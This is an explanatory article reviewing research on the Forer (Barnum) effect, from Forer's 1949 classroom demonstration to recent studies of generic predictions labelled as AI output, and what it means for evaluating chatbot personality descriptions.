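# Do users rate generic chatbot descriptions of their personality as accurate, and how can evaluations control for it?

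## The Forer experiment and why it matters for chatbots

The Forer effect, also called the Barnum effect, is the tendency to rate a generic description as an accurate account of oneself when someone presents it as personal. A generic description of a person's character is true of most people and uses nothing specific to the reader. In the late 1940s, the American psychologist Bertram Forer showed that such a description can earn a very high accuracy rating, which is the score a reader gives for how well a description fits them. Psychology teachers still repeat his demonstration to warn against judging a personality test by asking the people who took it.

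Chatbots raise the same problem. A user who asks a chatbot to describe their personality may find the answer strikingly accurate and rate it five out of five. A high average across several thousand such ratings is evidence that the chatbot understands its users only if descriptions written without any knowledge of them would have scored lower. The developer can't learn that from the average alone.

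Many people make such requests. Espinoza (2026), in *Descríbeme en una palabra*, reported that more than 790,000 users had joined an Instagram tag that invites people to ask ChatGPT to describe them. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes a similar built-in feature, an optional recap of how a person used the chatbot in 2025, including the main themes of their conversations. A writer for Android Authority opened the recap and found a chat style of "thoughtful curiosity, mixing realism, imagination, and humor". The writer took this to mean "nerd" and thought it was accurate. It may have been, but few people would reject a description that credits them with curiosity, realism, imagination and humour.

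Both companies and researchers cite users' accuracy ratings as evidence for personality assessments. 16Personalities, which runs a popular online personality questionnaire, cites a 91.2% accuracy rating from test takers when answering whether its test is reliable and valid. The company also publishes figures that don't depend on test takers' approval, such as correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 between the same people's scores five to seven months apart. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) use a mean perceived accuracy of 4 out of 5 as part of their case for chatbot profiling in consumer products.

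*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) examined social media posts about chatbot fortune-telling and found that in 34.45% of them, users expressed surprise that a prediction had matched reality. Many of these users treated the coincidence as validation and took the results more seriously afterwards. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes the apparent accuracy of such readings largely to the Forer effect and to confirmation bias, the habit of remembering hits and forgetting misses. It also notes that people have more reason to post about a surprising hit than about a dull or wrong answer, so online praise makes the readings look more accurate than users actually found them.

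### Forer's classroom

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes meeting a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting. The graphologist argued that his work had a scientific basis because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get the same degree of confirmation. His experiment on his own introductory psychology class in effect tested this claim.

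Forer had told the class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties, and secret hopes and ambitions. The students asked to take it, and 39 filled it in after he promised them short personality sketches. A week later each student received a typed sketch with their name on it, but the sketches were otherwise identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book he found on a newsstand. To keep the students from comparing papers, he encouraged their wish for secrecy and seated them two places apart, which didn't arouse suspicion because he had scheduled a quiz for that day.

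The statements in Forer's experiment included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." Not all were flattering; one was "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic."

The students read the sketch and made two ratings from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). For rating A they judged how effective the questionnaire was in revealing personality. For rating B they judged how far the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their own personality. Then they marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain. After collecting the papers, Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every hand went up. He read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

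Some secondary accounts give the average score as 4.26 and others as 4.30. Dickson and Kelly's (1985) literature review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, gives 4.3. Forer published only the number of students who chose each score, but the means can be calculated from those counts.

| What the students rated | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the questionnaire | 0 | 1 | 25 | 13 | 4.31 |
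| B: the sketch | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 4.26 |

The 4.26 figure is the sketch's accuracy rating, while the questionnaire scored 4.31. Both round to 4.3, which may be why they were confused.

When the students went through the 13 statements one by one, they accepted 10.2 as true on average, and only two students accepted all of them. Yet 16 students had given the sketch a perfect 5, so at least 14 gave it full marks but afterwards did not accept every statement as true of themselves. Ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements a student accepted, but ratings of the questionnaire showed no significant relation to that number. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

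Forer concluded that approval of the instrument was close to all-or-none, in that once a description fit well enough to win approval, further hits or misses made little difference. He also held that overall verdicts mislead more than judgments of individual statements. Both points apply to how feedback forms are worded. The question "How good is this chatbot at understanding people?" resembles Forer's rating A, which did not track the evidence. It is better to ask "How well does this description fit you?", which resembles rating B, but the answers can still mislead.

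Three weeks later, on a pretext, Forer asked the 32 original participants who were present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Eight students who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower score, and nobody remembered a higher one, so the group's mean fell from 4.34 to 4.06. Forer attributed this to injured self-esteem, since the students knew about the trick by then. Whatever the cause, a rating that someone recalls after learning how a study worked is not a substitute for the rating they gave at the time.

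Forer tested only one class of 39 students, and they were judging a test that he, their teacher, had devised and handed out. Every student was told the sketch was personal, and none received a real profile for comparison. Forer therefore showed that a generic description can score 4.26 out of 5 under favourable conditions, but he could not tell how much of the score came from the wording, the name at the top of the page or his own authority.

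### Meehl and the name "Barnum"

The Forer effect is also called the Barnum effect, a name the clinical psychologist Meehl proposed in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956). He borrowed it from a joke by his Minnesota colleague Donald Paterson, who spoke of personality description "after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the American showman. Meehl wanted the name to "stigmatize those pseudo-successful clinical procedures" in which a report fits the patient because it is trivial. He was criticizing psychologists who spent hours on tests and then wrote that a psychiatric patient had some trouble relating emotionally to others, which anyone could have written without meeting the patient.

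Meehl also complained that such reports hide specific and possibly wrong inferences among the safe ones. This second half of his definition may be the more important one for chatbots. A description made up of nine platitudes and one confident mistake can still get a good overall score because the platitudes raise it.

Behind the complaint lay some simple algebra about base rates. The base rate of a statement is the share of people of whom it is true. Suppose that 90 people in 100 have some trait, and that a test detects 80% of those who have it while wrongly flagging 15% of those who do not. Anyone who follows the test will miss 18 people and wrongly flag one or two more, for an average of 19.5 errors. Anyone who ignores the test and attributes the trait to everybody will make 10. In general, for a common trait, the blanket assertion makes fewer errors whenever

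P > q₂ / (q₁ + q₂)

where P is the base rate, q₁ the share of people with the trait whom the test misses, and q₂ the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. With the figures above the threshold is 0.85 / 1.05, or about 81%. The test in this example is a real one that carries real information, and on any trait more common than that it loses to a platitude. The consequence for chatbots is uncomfortable. If a developer scores descriptions by the share of statements that turn out true, a system that tries to work out what a particular user is like can score worse than one that sticks to what is true of nearly everyone.

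Meehl also reported a study that checked for the problem. Charles Halbower, a doctoral student, had drawn up standard descriptions for four types of patient, defined by their pattern of scores on a 550-item questionnaire. He measured how well each description correlated with a therapist's account of a new patient of that type. To test whether any description of a psychiatric patient would do as well, clinicians also described "the average patient", and Halbower scored their pooled description in the same way. It did badly for three of the types, with correlations of 0.09, 0.31 and 0.32, against 0.69, 0.68 and 0.84 for the standard descriptions. For the fourth and most common type, it reached 0.74, against 0.88. There was only one outpatient of each type, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But anyone who didn't know that the 0.74 came from a generic description would have thought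 it a very good result.

### The same trick on 2,269 students

Studying psychology does not seem to protect people much from the Barnum effect. Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, had 2,269 psychology undergraduates from five cohorts complete a fake personality test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point of the scale, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

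This sample is far larger than Forer's, but its result isn't comparable to his 4.26, which measured how well the description fit. The students gave only one rating, of how effective the *test* was, which corresponds to Forer's rating A. The two ratings behaved differently in Forer's own data. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, a commentary on the study, gives a mean effectiveness rating of 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it disagrees with the study's abstract on the number of cohorts, so the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, the modern students were somewhat less impressed than Forer's, whose mean for rating A was 4.31.

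### Three questions in one rating

*The Barnum Effect*, a Cal State Fullerton teaching page, concludes that "Self-validation is no validation." That is a good rule for dealing with psychics, but it is a little too strong for evaluating a chatbot. When 38 of Forer's 39 students agreed that they tended to be self-critical, most of them were probably right. The problem is using one number to answer three separate questions.

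An accuracy rating bears most directly on whether the text is true of the reader. Readers have a lifetime of evidence about themselves, so their ratings are somewhat informative even if vanity and politeness distort them. Forer granted that a universally valid statement is true of the individual who accepts it.

A description can be true of a reader without being any truer of them than of other people. Forer compared this to having two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and therefore useless for telling one from another. He argued that nearly every psychological trait is present in everyone to some degree, and that people differ in how much of it they have. To judge whether a description singles them out, readers would need to know how strongly other people would agree with it, and they usually don't. If the description is a category with a published size, they have some information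 about this. India Weekly reported that the ChatGPT recap labelled one user a "Navigator", an archetype that by OpenAI's count covers 22.9% of its users. The label distinguishes these users from the other 77.1%, but not from one another. And 22.9% is only the share of users who receive the label; the share it would fit equally well could be much larger.

A true and fairly unusual statement about a user can still be a guess rather than something the system learned from them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests for this directly. It gives a model a few facts that a user has revealed, then sets it tasks such as describing the user's home or naming what stresses the user most. A judge receives the revealed facts, the response and the user's actual attributes, and assesses whether the revealed facts give any grounds for the claims about the user. This has to be assessed separately from whether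 the claims are true, because a model may describe a small flat full of books to a user who lives in one, even though nothing the user typed suggested it. The user would give that description a five whether the model had guessed it or worked it out from their conversations.

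## Why a generic description feels accurate

Forer's experiment did not show how much the wording, the label and his own authority each contributed to the ratings. Later psychologists separately varied how flattering the text was, who had supposedly written it and whether readers believed it was about them. Some of the causes they proposed are well supported, but others rest mostly on plausibility. Psychologists also disagree about whether readers who give high ratings are making a mistake.

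### Base rates

The simplest explanation is that most of the statements are true of most people. If each of 13 statements is true of 80% of people, the average reader will find 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 of them true, and Forer's students accepted an average of 10.2. If the statements are also independent of one another, the number a reader accepts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 13 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. This distribution also predicts how much the students should differ.

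| Statements accepted | Students expected in a class of 39 | Students in Forer's class |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 7 or fewer | 1.2 | 1 |

The match is partly luck, because students did not accept all the statements equally often. Nearly everyone accepted the one about self-criticism, while only 12 students accepted the one about unrealistic aspirations. But if the statements really are true of that many people, vanity and gullibility aren't needed to explain how many the students ticked.

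A statement that is true of most people gives little information about any one of them. A true statement with base rate p, the share of people it is true of, carries log₂(1/p) bits about a person, where each bit halves the number of people who could fit. At p = 0.8 that is about 0.32 bits, and at p = 0.2 it is about 2.3 bits, roughly seven times as much. If we take the share of Forer's students who accepted a statement as its base rate, the self-criticism statement in his sketch carried 0.04 bits, and the one about unrealistic aspirations, which the fewest students accepted, carried the most, at 1.7 bits.

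Suppose a second description also has 13 statements, each true of only 20% of people, and seven of them are right. Those seven carry about 16 bits of information if they are independent, against 3.3 bits for the 10.4 true statements in the generic text. This comparison slightly favors the second description because it ignores the six mistakes, which would mislead anyone who relied on them. A reader who counts true statements will still prefer the generic text. These figures also assume that someone knows which statements are true. An outsider who doesn't know learns nothing about a particular recipient from a text that everyone receives.

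Writers of generic descriptions can draw on many statements that most people accept. Davis (2005), in *A new look at an old phenomenon*, took 441 personality statements from astrology books and asked 386 people whether the statements described them. For 150 of the statements, more than 72.5% of both the men and the women said yes. Most of Forer's 13 statements fell short of that threshold in Davis's sample, but eight would have met it in Forer's own class. Forer's students may have differed from Davis's raters. Some may also have accepted statements they would have rejected on a questionnaire, because a psychologist had told them that the statements were about them. If so, base rates are only part of the explanation.

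### Two-sided wording

One of Forer's statements described the reader as sometimes extroverted and sociable, and at other times introverted and reserved. Almost anyone can remember being both, and a reader who identifies strongly with one half can treat the other as the exception. In a 1955 study that Dickson and Kelly quote, the psychologist Norman Sundberg called such statements "double-headed". He listed them as one element of a generic description, along with statements that are vague, favourable or typical of the reader's group, such as telling students that studying is not always easy.

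The evidence that two-sided wording makes a description feel accurate is mostly indirect. Three of Forer's statements join opposites, and on average 85% of the class accepted them, compared with 75% for the other ten. But an even larger share accepted the one-sided statement about self-criticism, so a statement doesn't need two sides to be widely accepted. None of the experiments in Dickson and Kelly's review compared one-sided and two-sided versions of the same statement. Two-sided wording probably works by producing a high base rate, since a statement that covers both possibilities is true of more people than either half alone.

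Readers can notice that a description would fit most people when someone asks them to think about it. Gao and Qi (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests*, gave 79 Chinese university students the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Every student then received the same description as their result. It first described the reader as very considerate, then as occasionally selfish. One of the five students interviewed later said that most people would find such a text accurate because it covers both sides.

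People interpret descriptions of themselves generously, but only up to a point. Dickson and Kelly point out that few people would accept "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey." They also cite a 1979 study by Dana and Fouke as evidence that people can often easily tell true from false feedback when it is specific.

### Favourability

People accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. The descriptions Sundberg's readers accepted most had five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, and those they accepted least had two. He counted the statements after the fact, but several later experimenters varied favourability deliberately and confirmed the pattern. Dickson and Kelly found one exception, a 1973 experiment in which judges scored the readers' comments instead of asking readers for ratings. When two later teams repeated it with readers' own ratings, readers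 accepted the flattering text more readily. Davies (1997), in *Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information*, found the same preference among 71 college students.

People may accept flattering statements out of vanity, or because such statements are true of more people. For example, more people are reasonably kind to their friends than are habitually cruel. Davis found that the more socially desirable a statement was, the more people said it described them, which fits either explanation. *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures* (Rutledge, 1995) reports that when C. R. Snyder and Shenkel adjusted for base rates in 1976, favourability no longer made a significant difference. Rutledge also gave 35 students either Forer's sketch or a more flattering version of it, and their ratings did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, partly because the sample was small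 and partly because, as Rutledge acknowledges, ratings of Forer's sketch may already have been too high to leave room for improvement.

A better test needs statements that separate how flattering a description is from how many people it is true of. Farley-Icard, in *Factors that influence the Barnum Effect*, had people rate 185 statements to build such a set. It includes "rare virtues", which are flattering but true of few people, and "common faults", which are unflattering but true of many. Readers are responding to flattery if they accept the rare virtues and reject the common faults, and to the facts if they do the reverse.

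In two of the studies that Dickson and Kelly review, whether readers accepted a negative statement also depended partly on whether the rest of the profile was positive or negative. So when a user accepts one criticism in an otherwise positive chatbot description, this does not show that they judged the criticism on its merits.

### Prestige of the source

Experimenters have had trouble showing that readers believe a psychologist more than a fellow student. Dickson and Kelly give average ratings from several experiments in which readers judged generic text from more and less impressive sources. The number of readers is in brackets.

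| Less impressive source | Mean | More impressive source | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced student | 4.05 (79) | Professional psychologist | 4.38 (57) |
| Graduate student | 4.6 (20) | Clinical psychologist | 4.6 (20) |
| Fellow student | 2.37 (29) | Psychologist | 3.48 (29) |
| Satirical test | 3.84 (13) | Valid test | 4.06 (16) |
| Test presented as invalid | 3.55 (27) | Test presented as valid | 4.29 (24) |

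The researchers did not count any of these gaps as a real difference, and Dickson and Kelly conclude that the status of the source generally doesn't matter. The 2.37 is probably a misprint, because a gap of more than a point between groups of 29 would normally be significant. Even without that figure, the more impressive source scored higher in three comparisons and tied in the fourth. A difference of a third of a point can easily go undetected in groups this small, so the table supports a modest effect of prestige better than it supports no effect.

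Other experiments also found that the supposed source of a description had no significant effect on how people rated it. Rutledge told students that their analysis would come from a psychologist with a doctorate, a clinician with a master's degree or a computer. The students had given these sources average confidence scores of 7.2, 5.5 and 4.9 on a ten-point scale, but their assigned source made no significant difference to how they rated the text. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, found no difference between descriptions supposedly derived from psychological testing, handwriting and astrology. Bradley and Bradley (1977), in *Experimenter Prestige and Feedback Related to Acceptance of Genuine Personality Interpretations*, found that prestige made no difference to the acceptance of genuine profiles either.

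People may be less willing to accept an unfavourable description if it comes from someone of low status. Rutledge describes a 1976 experiment by Halperin and colleagues in which readers accepted favourable feedback more than unfavourable feedback when the assessor had low status, but accepted both when the assessor had high status.

How readers think a description was produced may slightly affect how they rate it. In a 1974 experiment, Snyder told readers that the same text came from a projective test (one that interprets answers to ambiguous material, such as inkblots), an interview or an objective questionnaire, and they rated it 4.54, 4.36 and 4.22 respectively. Richards and Merrens had found the same order in 1971, but their differences were not significant. When Merrens and Richards gave readers a short, medium or long questionnaire, those who took the short one thought most highly of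 the resulting description. In two other experiments, it made no difference whether the description was a computer printout or handwritten, but reactions to a printout in the 1970s or 1980s are a poor guide to how people now react to text from an AI.

### The belief that the text is about oneself

There is much stronger evidence that readers rate a description as more accurate when told it was written for them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave readers a generic description, telling some that it was written specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly list several replications and two studies where the difference was not significant. The label effect is the change in rating that comes from telling readers a text was written for them, with the text held constant.

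Another of Snyder's experiments from 1974 shows how large it can be. According to SciTechDaily, student "astrologers" prepared supposed horoscopes for three groups of volunteers, who had given them no birth information, partial information or an exact date of birth. All three groups received the same general description. Ambidextrous' *Valuing the Irrational* gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

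- 3.24 from readers who were told that the statements were generally true of people
- 3.76 from readers who thought the text drew on their year and month of birth
- 4.38 from readers who thought it drew on the year, month and day

The label raised the rating here by 1.14 points, from 3.24 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a move from 56% to 85% of the way up the scale, and Forer's 4.26 is also 85% of the way up his scale from 0 to 5. The readers and procedures differed, so we can't calculate from these figures how much of Forer's result came from his label, but it could easily have been a large part.

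Readers also gave higher ratings when they thought more personal information had gone into the text. This complicates evaluations of chatbots that have access to months of a user's conversations. Users know about this access and may rate a description as more accurate because of it, whether or not the chatbot used any of those conversations.

The label affects individual statements as well as whole descriptions. Davies found that students rated the same statements as more accurate when they appeared as feedback than when they appeared as test items, as had an earlier experiment by the psychologist Christopher Layne. Along with differences between the samples, this could explain why Forer's statements were rated as more accurate in his class than on Davis's questionnaire.

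### Differences between readers

Studies of who is most susceptible have had mixed results. In a 1965 study that Dickson and Kelly cite, Mosher found that people with a strong need for social approval were more accepting of favourable descriptions and less accepting of unfavourable ones, but the correlations were only about 0.3 in size. Some studies found higher acceptance among people who believe that outside forces control their lives, but at least one found no significant relationship.

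Most studies find no difference in how readily men and women accept generic descriptions. In Gao and Qi's experiment, women rated the description 7.68 out of 10 and men 7.13, not a significant difference. However, in *Sex, Gullibility, and the Barnum Effect*, Piper-Terry and Downey (1998) had 75 undergraduates give projective tests to friends and found that women accepted the friends' feedback more readily than men.

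Training in psychological assessment seems to help people recognize generic descriptions. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1976 study in which first-year psychology students saw no difference in usefulness between a real profile and a generic one, while clinical psychology students rated the real one as more informative and more useful. In another study, senior psychology majors gave generic text lower ratings than less advanced students did. Experience managing people may not help in the same way, since Stagner found in 1958 that personnel managers and industrial supervisors accepted generic descriptions as readily as college students did.

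Belief in the method is a better predictor of accuracy ratings. Gao and Qi found a correlation of 0.78 between students' belief in personality tests and how accurate they rated the description. They concluded that belief drives the effect, but they asked about both after the students had read the description, so seeing an apparently accurate result could also have increased students' belief in tests. Rutledge avoided this problem by asking about confidence beforehand and found a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy ratings, whereas Snyder and colleagues had earlier found only 0.12.

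Some apparent differences in gullibility turn out to be differences in how well the text fits. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, measured the Big Five, the standard five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), in 243 Lithuanian students. Some weeks later each student received one of four kinds of feedback:

- a description that matched their scores
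- a description as far from their scores as possible
- a flattering description
- a description that placed them near the average on every trait

In the group that received the flattering text, more conscientious students gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), and more neurotic students gave lower ones (−0.44). The text called its readers conscientious and emotionally stable, so these differences seem to reflect how well it fit each student more than how susceptible each was to flattery. When Poškus controlled for how accurate the students had found each separate statement, the correlations shrank to 0.10 and −0.10.

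Poškus treated what remained after this adjustment as the real Barnum effect and reported new links between it and personality. These links are unconvincing. He tested 140 correlations, covering 35 traits and sub-traits in each of four groups, and five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance.

### Are the readers gullible?

Forer subtitled his paper "a classroom demonstration of gullibility". From the late 1970s onwards, Layne objected that it is rational for readers to accept generic descriptions, because the statements are true of them. Dickson and Kelly largely agree, arguing that people accept such statements because they fit and because readers have nothing else to compare them with. Forer's defenders can accept all of this. They object when readers go on to conclude that the text captures something special about them or that the test behind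 it works.

A generic description can get a high average rating because readers are gullible or because it is true of most people. Gao and Qi's students rated the description 7.46 out of 10 on average, and Gao and Qi took this as proof of the Barnum effect because it was well above the midpoint of the scale. But if 80% of the statements were true of a typical student, a careful student might well rate the description 8. Gao and Qi did not measure how often each statement was true of students or show anyone a different description, so their result fits either explanation.

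Poškus's experiment is more useful here, and it supports Layne fairly well. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 6 for the real, flattering and average descriptions and 5 for the reversed one. The difference between real and reversed was large (about one standard deviation), so the students were not accepting just anything. For four of the five traits, their ratings of individual statements in the flattering text also tracked their measured personalities. Still, 5 is a high rating for a description designed to be wrong, partly because many people are close to average on any given trait, and for them even the opposite description isn't far off.

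*Computer assessment of personality* describes an experiment in which people rated lists of traits and computer-written profiles, some their own and some belonging to another participant. They thought other people's were as accurate as their own. The full profiles were rated no more accurate than plain lists of trait names, so the researchers attributed the result to general gullibility rather than the impressiveness of psychological tests.

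The label effect is harder for Layne to explain. Telling readers that a statement was written for them does not make it truer, so readers who report only what is true should give the same rating either way. Layne could answer that it is reasonable to trust an informed source. In discussing Piper-Terry and Downey's result, *Gender and the Barnum Effect* (Layne, 1998) argues similarly that women reveal more of themselves to their friends and so have good reason to think their friends' feedback is accurate. This argument is plausible for friends but works less well for a stranger who knows the reader's birth date. And if readers were sensibly deferring to expertise, the prestige experiments should have found a much clearer advantage for a psychologist over a student.

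Whether readers say a generic description is unique to them depends on how researchers ask. In four studies that Dickson and Kelly cite, people said that a generic description was truer of them than of people in general. But in 1977 Greene asked readers directly, "Does this interpretation describe you as a unique person?" They said it was accurate but did not describe them uniquely, and recognized that it would fit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later compared a generic text with a real profile and one based on reversed scores. Readers rated the generic text the most accurate of the three and the least individual.

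This suggests that people can recognize a platitude when asked to look for one. Uniqueness ratings shouldn't replace accuracy ratings, though, because readers also rated the deliberately wrong profile as more individual than the generic one. The question also needs careful wording. Rutledge told students that someone had tried to fit the profile to them as unique individuals, then asked how well it had worked. Their answers correlated 0.76 with their accuracy ratings, so he learned little from the additional question.

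In *Belief in Astrology*, French, Fowler and colleagues (1991) set out to test an objection like Layne's. They gave 52 people, most of them sixth-form students, three computer-printed horoscopes. One was based on the reader's date of birth, one was another person's, and the third was Forer's sketch without the statement about sexual adjustment. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the real horoscope 3.08, the random one 3.06 and the generic text 3.69. Strong believers in astrology rated the generic text 4.14 and non-believers rated it 3.29, but with only seven strong believers the difference was not significant.

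French and colleagues also asked how general each horoscope was, on a scale that ran from "very general" to "very applicable to you personally". Readers placed the generic text closest to the personal end. For the researchers this showed that people don't recognize how widely such a text applies. The question is flawed, however, because a statement can be very general and apply perfectly to the person reading it, and the scale made readers choose. (The published averages for the whole group are also wrong, as each is lower than the averages of all three subgroups it combines, though the generic text leads in every subgroup.)

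Their last question, whether each horoscope was evidence for astrology, is closer to the mistake that Forer had in mind. Eleven readers said yes to the real horoscope, 12 to the random one and 20 to the generic text, which had the broadest appeal but nothing to do with their birth dates. Those 20 may have been right that the description fitted them, but they were wrong to treat the fit as evidence for astrology. Still, 32 of the 52 readers did not make this mistake, so it is common but not universal.

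Reading a description may also change the self-image people judge it against. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly recount, volunteers read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in desire for change, then filled in part of a personality questionnaire. Those described as high in these traits rated themselves higher on them. If a user reads a chatbot's description before completing a questionnaire, their answers could match the description for the same reason, and the match would look like independent confirmation.

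## Experiments with generic text labelled as AI output

Most research on the Forer effect predates chatbots, so participants were told that the generic texts were written by psychologists or astrologers, or printed by a computer. A few researchers have since shown people fixed or random output and told them that an algorithm had derived it from their answers or writing. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed of these experiments, which compared AI with astrology and personality testing.

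### Predictions after an investment game

Lee and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 238 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test adapted from the Myers-Briggs and played an investment game. For ten rounds they divided 10,000 virtual dollars among high-, medium- and low-risk investments, and were told that good results would raise their pay. They expected astrology, personality analysis and AI each to predict their behaviour as investors from this information.

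The researchers had written the predictions beforehand and used ChatGPT-4 to produce variations. Half of the participants received a positive version, which described them as rational investors who keep a good grasp of their emotions and will earn above-average returns. The other half received a negative version, which described them as impulsive investors who will earn below-average returns. Each participant read three predictions in random order, one from each supposed source. The three were nearly identical apart from the opening sentences about the source.

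Participants then rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements covered each of four qualities: the prediction's validity (whether it was convincing and accurate), its personalization (whether it described the participant), its usefulness, and the reliability of its source.

Positive predictions attributed to AI had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 among women with a bachelor's degree and average scores on the other traits measured, the reference group in the statistical model. Positive predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 lower. Those attributed to the personality test scored 0.07 higher, which was not a significant difference. Negative predictions scored 1.19 lower than positive ones, and this gap did not differ significantly between sources. The estimate for negative predictions attributed to AI is therefore 3.91, just below the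 scale's midpoint of 4.

Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but the plain averages support this only for the positive version. Those averages come from *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis on the same 238 people, and apparently combine the three sources. The last column shows the midpoint between the two versions' averages.

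| What participants rated | Positive version | Negative version | Midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 4.3 |
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 | 4.4 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 3.7 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 4.0 |

Participants were randomly assigned one of two contradictory versions. If they ignored the labels and compared the text only with their own view of themselves, people who thought they were rational investors would agree with one version and disagree with the other. The two average ratings should then lie about equally far above and below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The validity ratings come fairly close to this, since the value halfway between their two averages is 4.3. The labels, politeness or something else could explain the extra 0.3 or so points of agreement. The rest of the positive version's lead over the midpoint may only mean that people think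 they are sensible with money.

Favourable text also got higher ratings in most of the older research. Lee describes the difference between the two versions as a 36% increase in validity, based on a second model's estimate of 1.37 points. The figure in points is easier to interpret because percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

### Agreeing with a text without trusting its source

The personalization ratings used two statements, "I can identify with the prediction" and "The prediction describes me very well." Neither addresses whether the text would fit other people less well, so a high score doesn't show that participants thought it was unique to them. The second is an ordinary accuracy rating, much like the one Forer's students gave their sketch.

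Participants rated personalization 0.23 higher than validity, which gives a rating of 5.33 for a positive AI prediction in the reference group. That is 72% of the way up the scale, compared with 85% for Forer's sketch. They rated reliability 0.91 lower than validity, at 4.19. So they agreed that the text described them but were nearly neutral about whether to trust its source.

The difference was even larger for astrology. For the same group, the model's estimates add up to 4.90 for how well the astrological prediction described them and 3.22 for the reliability of the source. Replacing astrology with AI raised the reliability rating by about one point, but raised the rating of how well the prediction described them by less than half a point. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense can still recognize themselves in a horoscope. Forer's students, by contrast, rated the questionnaire about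 as highly as the sketch, though they were judging their own teacher's test.

### Which participants were more convinced

People who scored higher on a paranormal belief questionnaire, where scores ran from 15 to 95, found the AI predictions more valid. Validity ratings rose by 0.02 points for each point on the questionnaire, so two people one standard deviation apart (about 20 points) would differ by 0.4 points. The association was somewhat stronger for reliability and usefulness, and stronger for astrology than for AI.

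"Paranormal" is a broad term here, since four of the 15 items concern traditional religious beliefs, including belief in God and in heaven and hell. Agreeing with any of the 15 items counts as belief, and participants also rated the predictions by agreeing or disagreeing, so anyone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would score high on both, even if superstition had nothing to do with it. Participants also answered these questions after reading the predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest that this order may have distorted their measure of gullibility, which did not predict the ratings, and it could have affected the other questionnaires as well.

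Positive attitudes to AI had a similar association with validity, at 0.04 points for each point on a scale from 4 to 40, or about 0.35 points per standard deviation. The association with reliability was nearly twice as strong, which makes sense because people who like AI have more reason to trust it as a source. Lee and colleagues also report that these attitudes were not associated with higher ratings for astrology. But the difference they published between AI and astrology, 0.24 points for each point of attitude, can't be right, because over the whole attitude scale it would exceed the length of the rating scale.

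The researchers had expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology or personality tests. They measured cognitive style with questions about enjoying difficult thinking and with short puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. More analytic participants gave slightly higher validity ratings, by 0.13 points for each point of the combined score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.26, so the result neither establishes an effect nor rules out a small one. It is evidence against the idea that analytic thinkers were more skeptical of the predictions. They may have had no reason to reject a text that agreed with what they already believed about themselves.

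Participants who were more interested in their future investment behaviour gave higher ratings, while older and more conscientious participants gave lower ones. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made no significant difference. All of these associations were much smaller than the gap in ratings between the positive and negative versions.

Lee and colleagues put most weight on the finding that participants who believed the astrology and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI predictions. A model containing those ratings and the participants' traits accounted for 76% of the variation in belief in AI. They call this "rational superstition", meaning that people treat AI somewhat as they treat astrology. The simpler explanation is that each participant rated nearly the same text three times. Someone who thinks of themselves as a rational investor should agree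 each time with a text that says so, whoever supposedly wrote it. The researchers controlled for whether the predictions were positive or negative, but people who received the same version can still differ in how well it matches their view of themselves.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment shows that people will give fairly high accuracy ratings to a favourable text that supposedly came from an AI but wasn't based on any information about them. It can't show how much the AI label contributed to the ratings, because every participant believed that all three predictions were personal. It lacked a comparison group who read the same text as a statement about investors in general.

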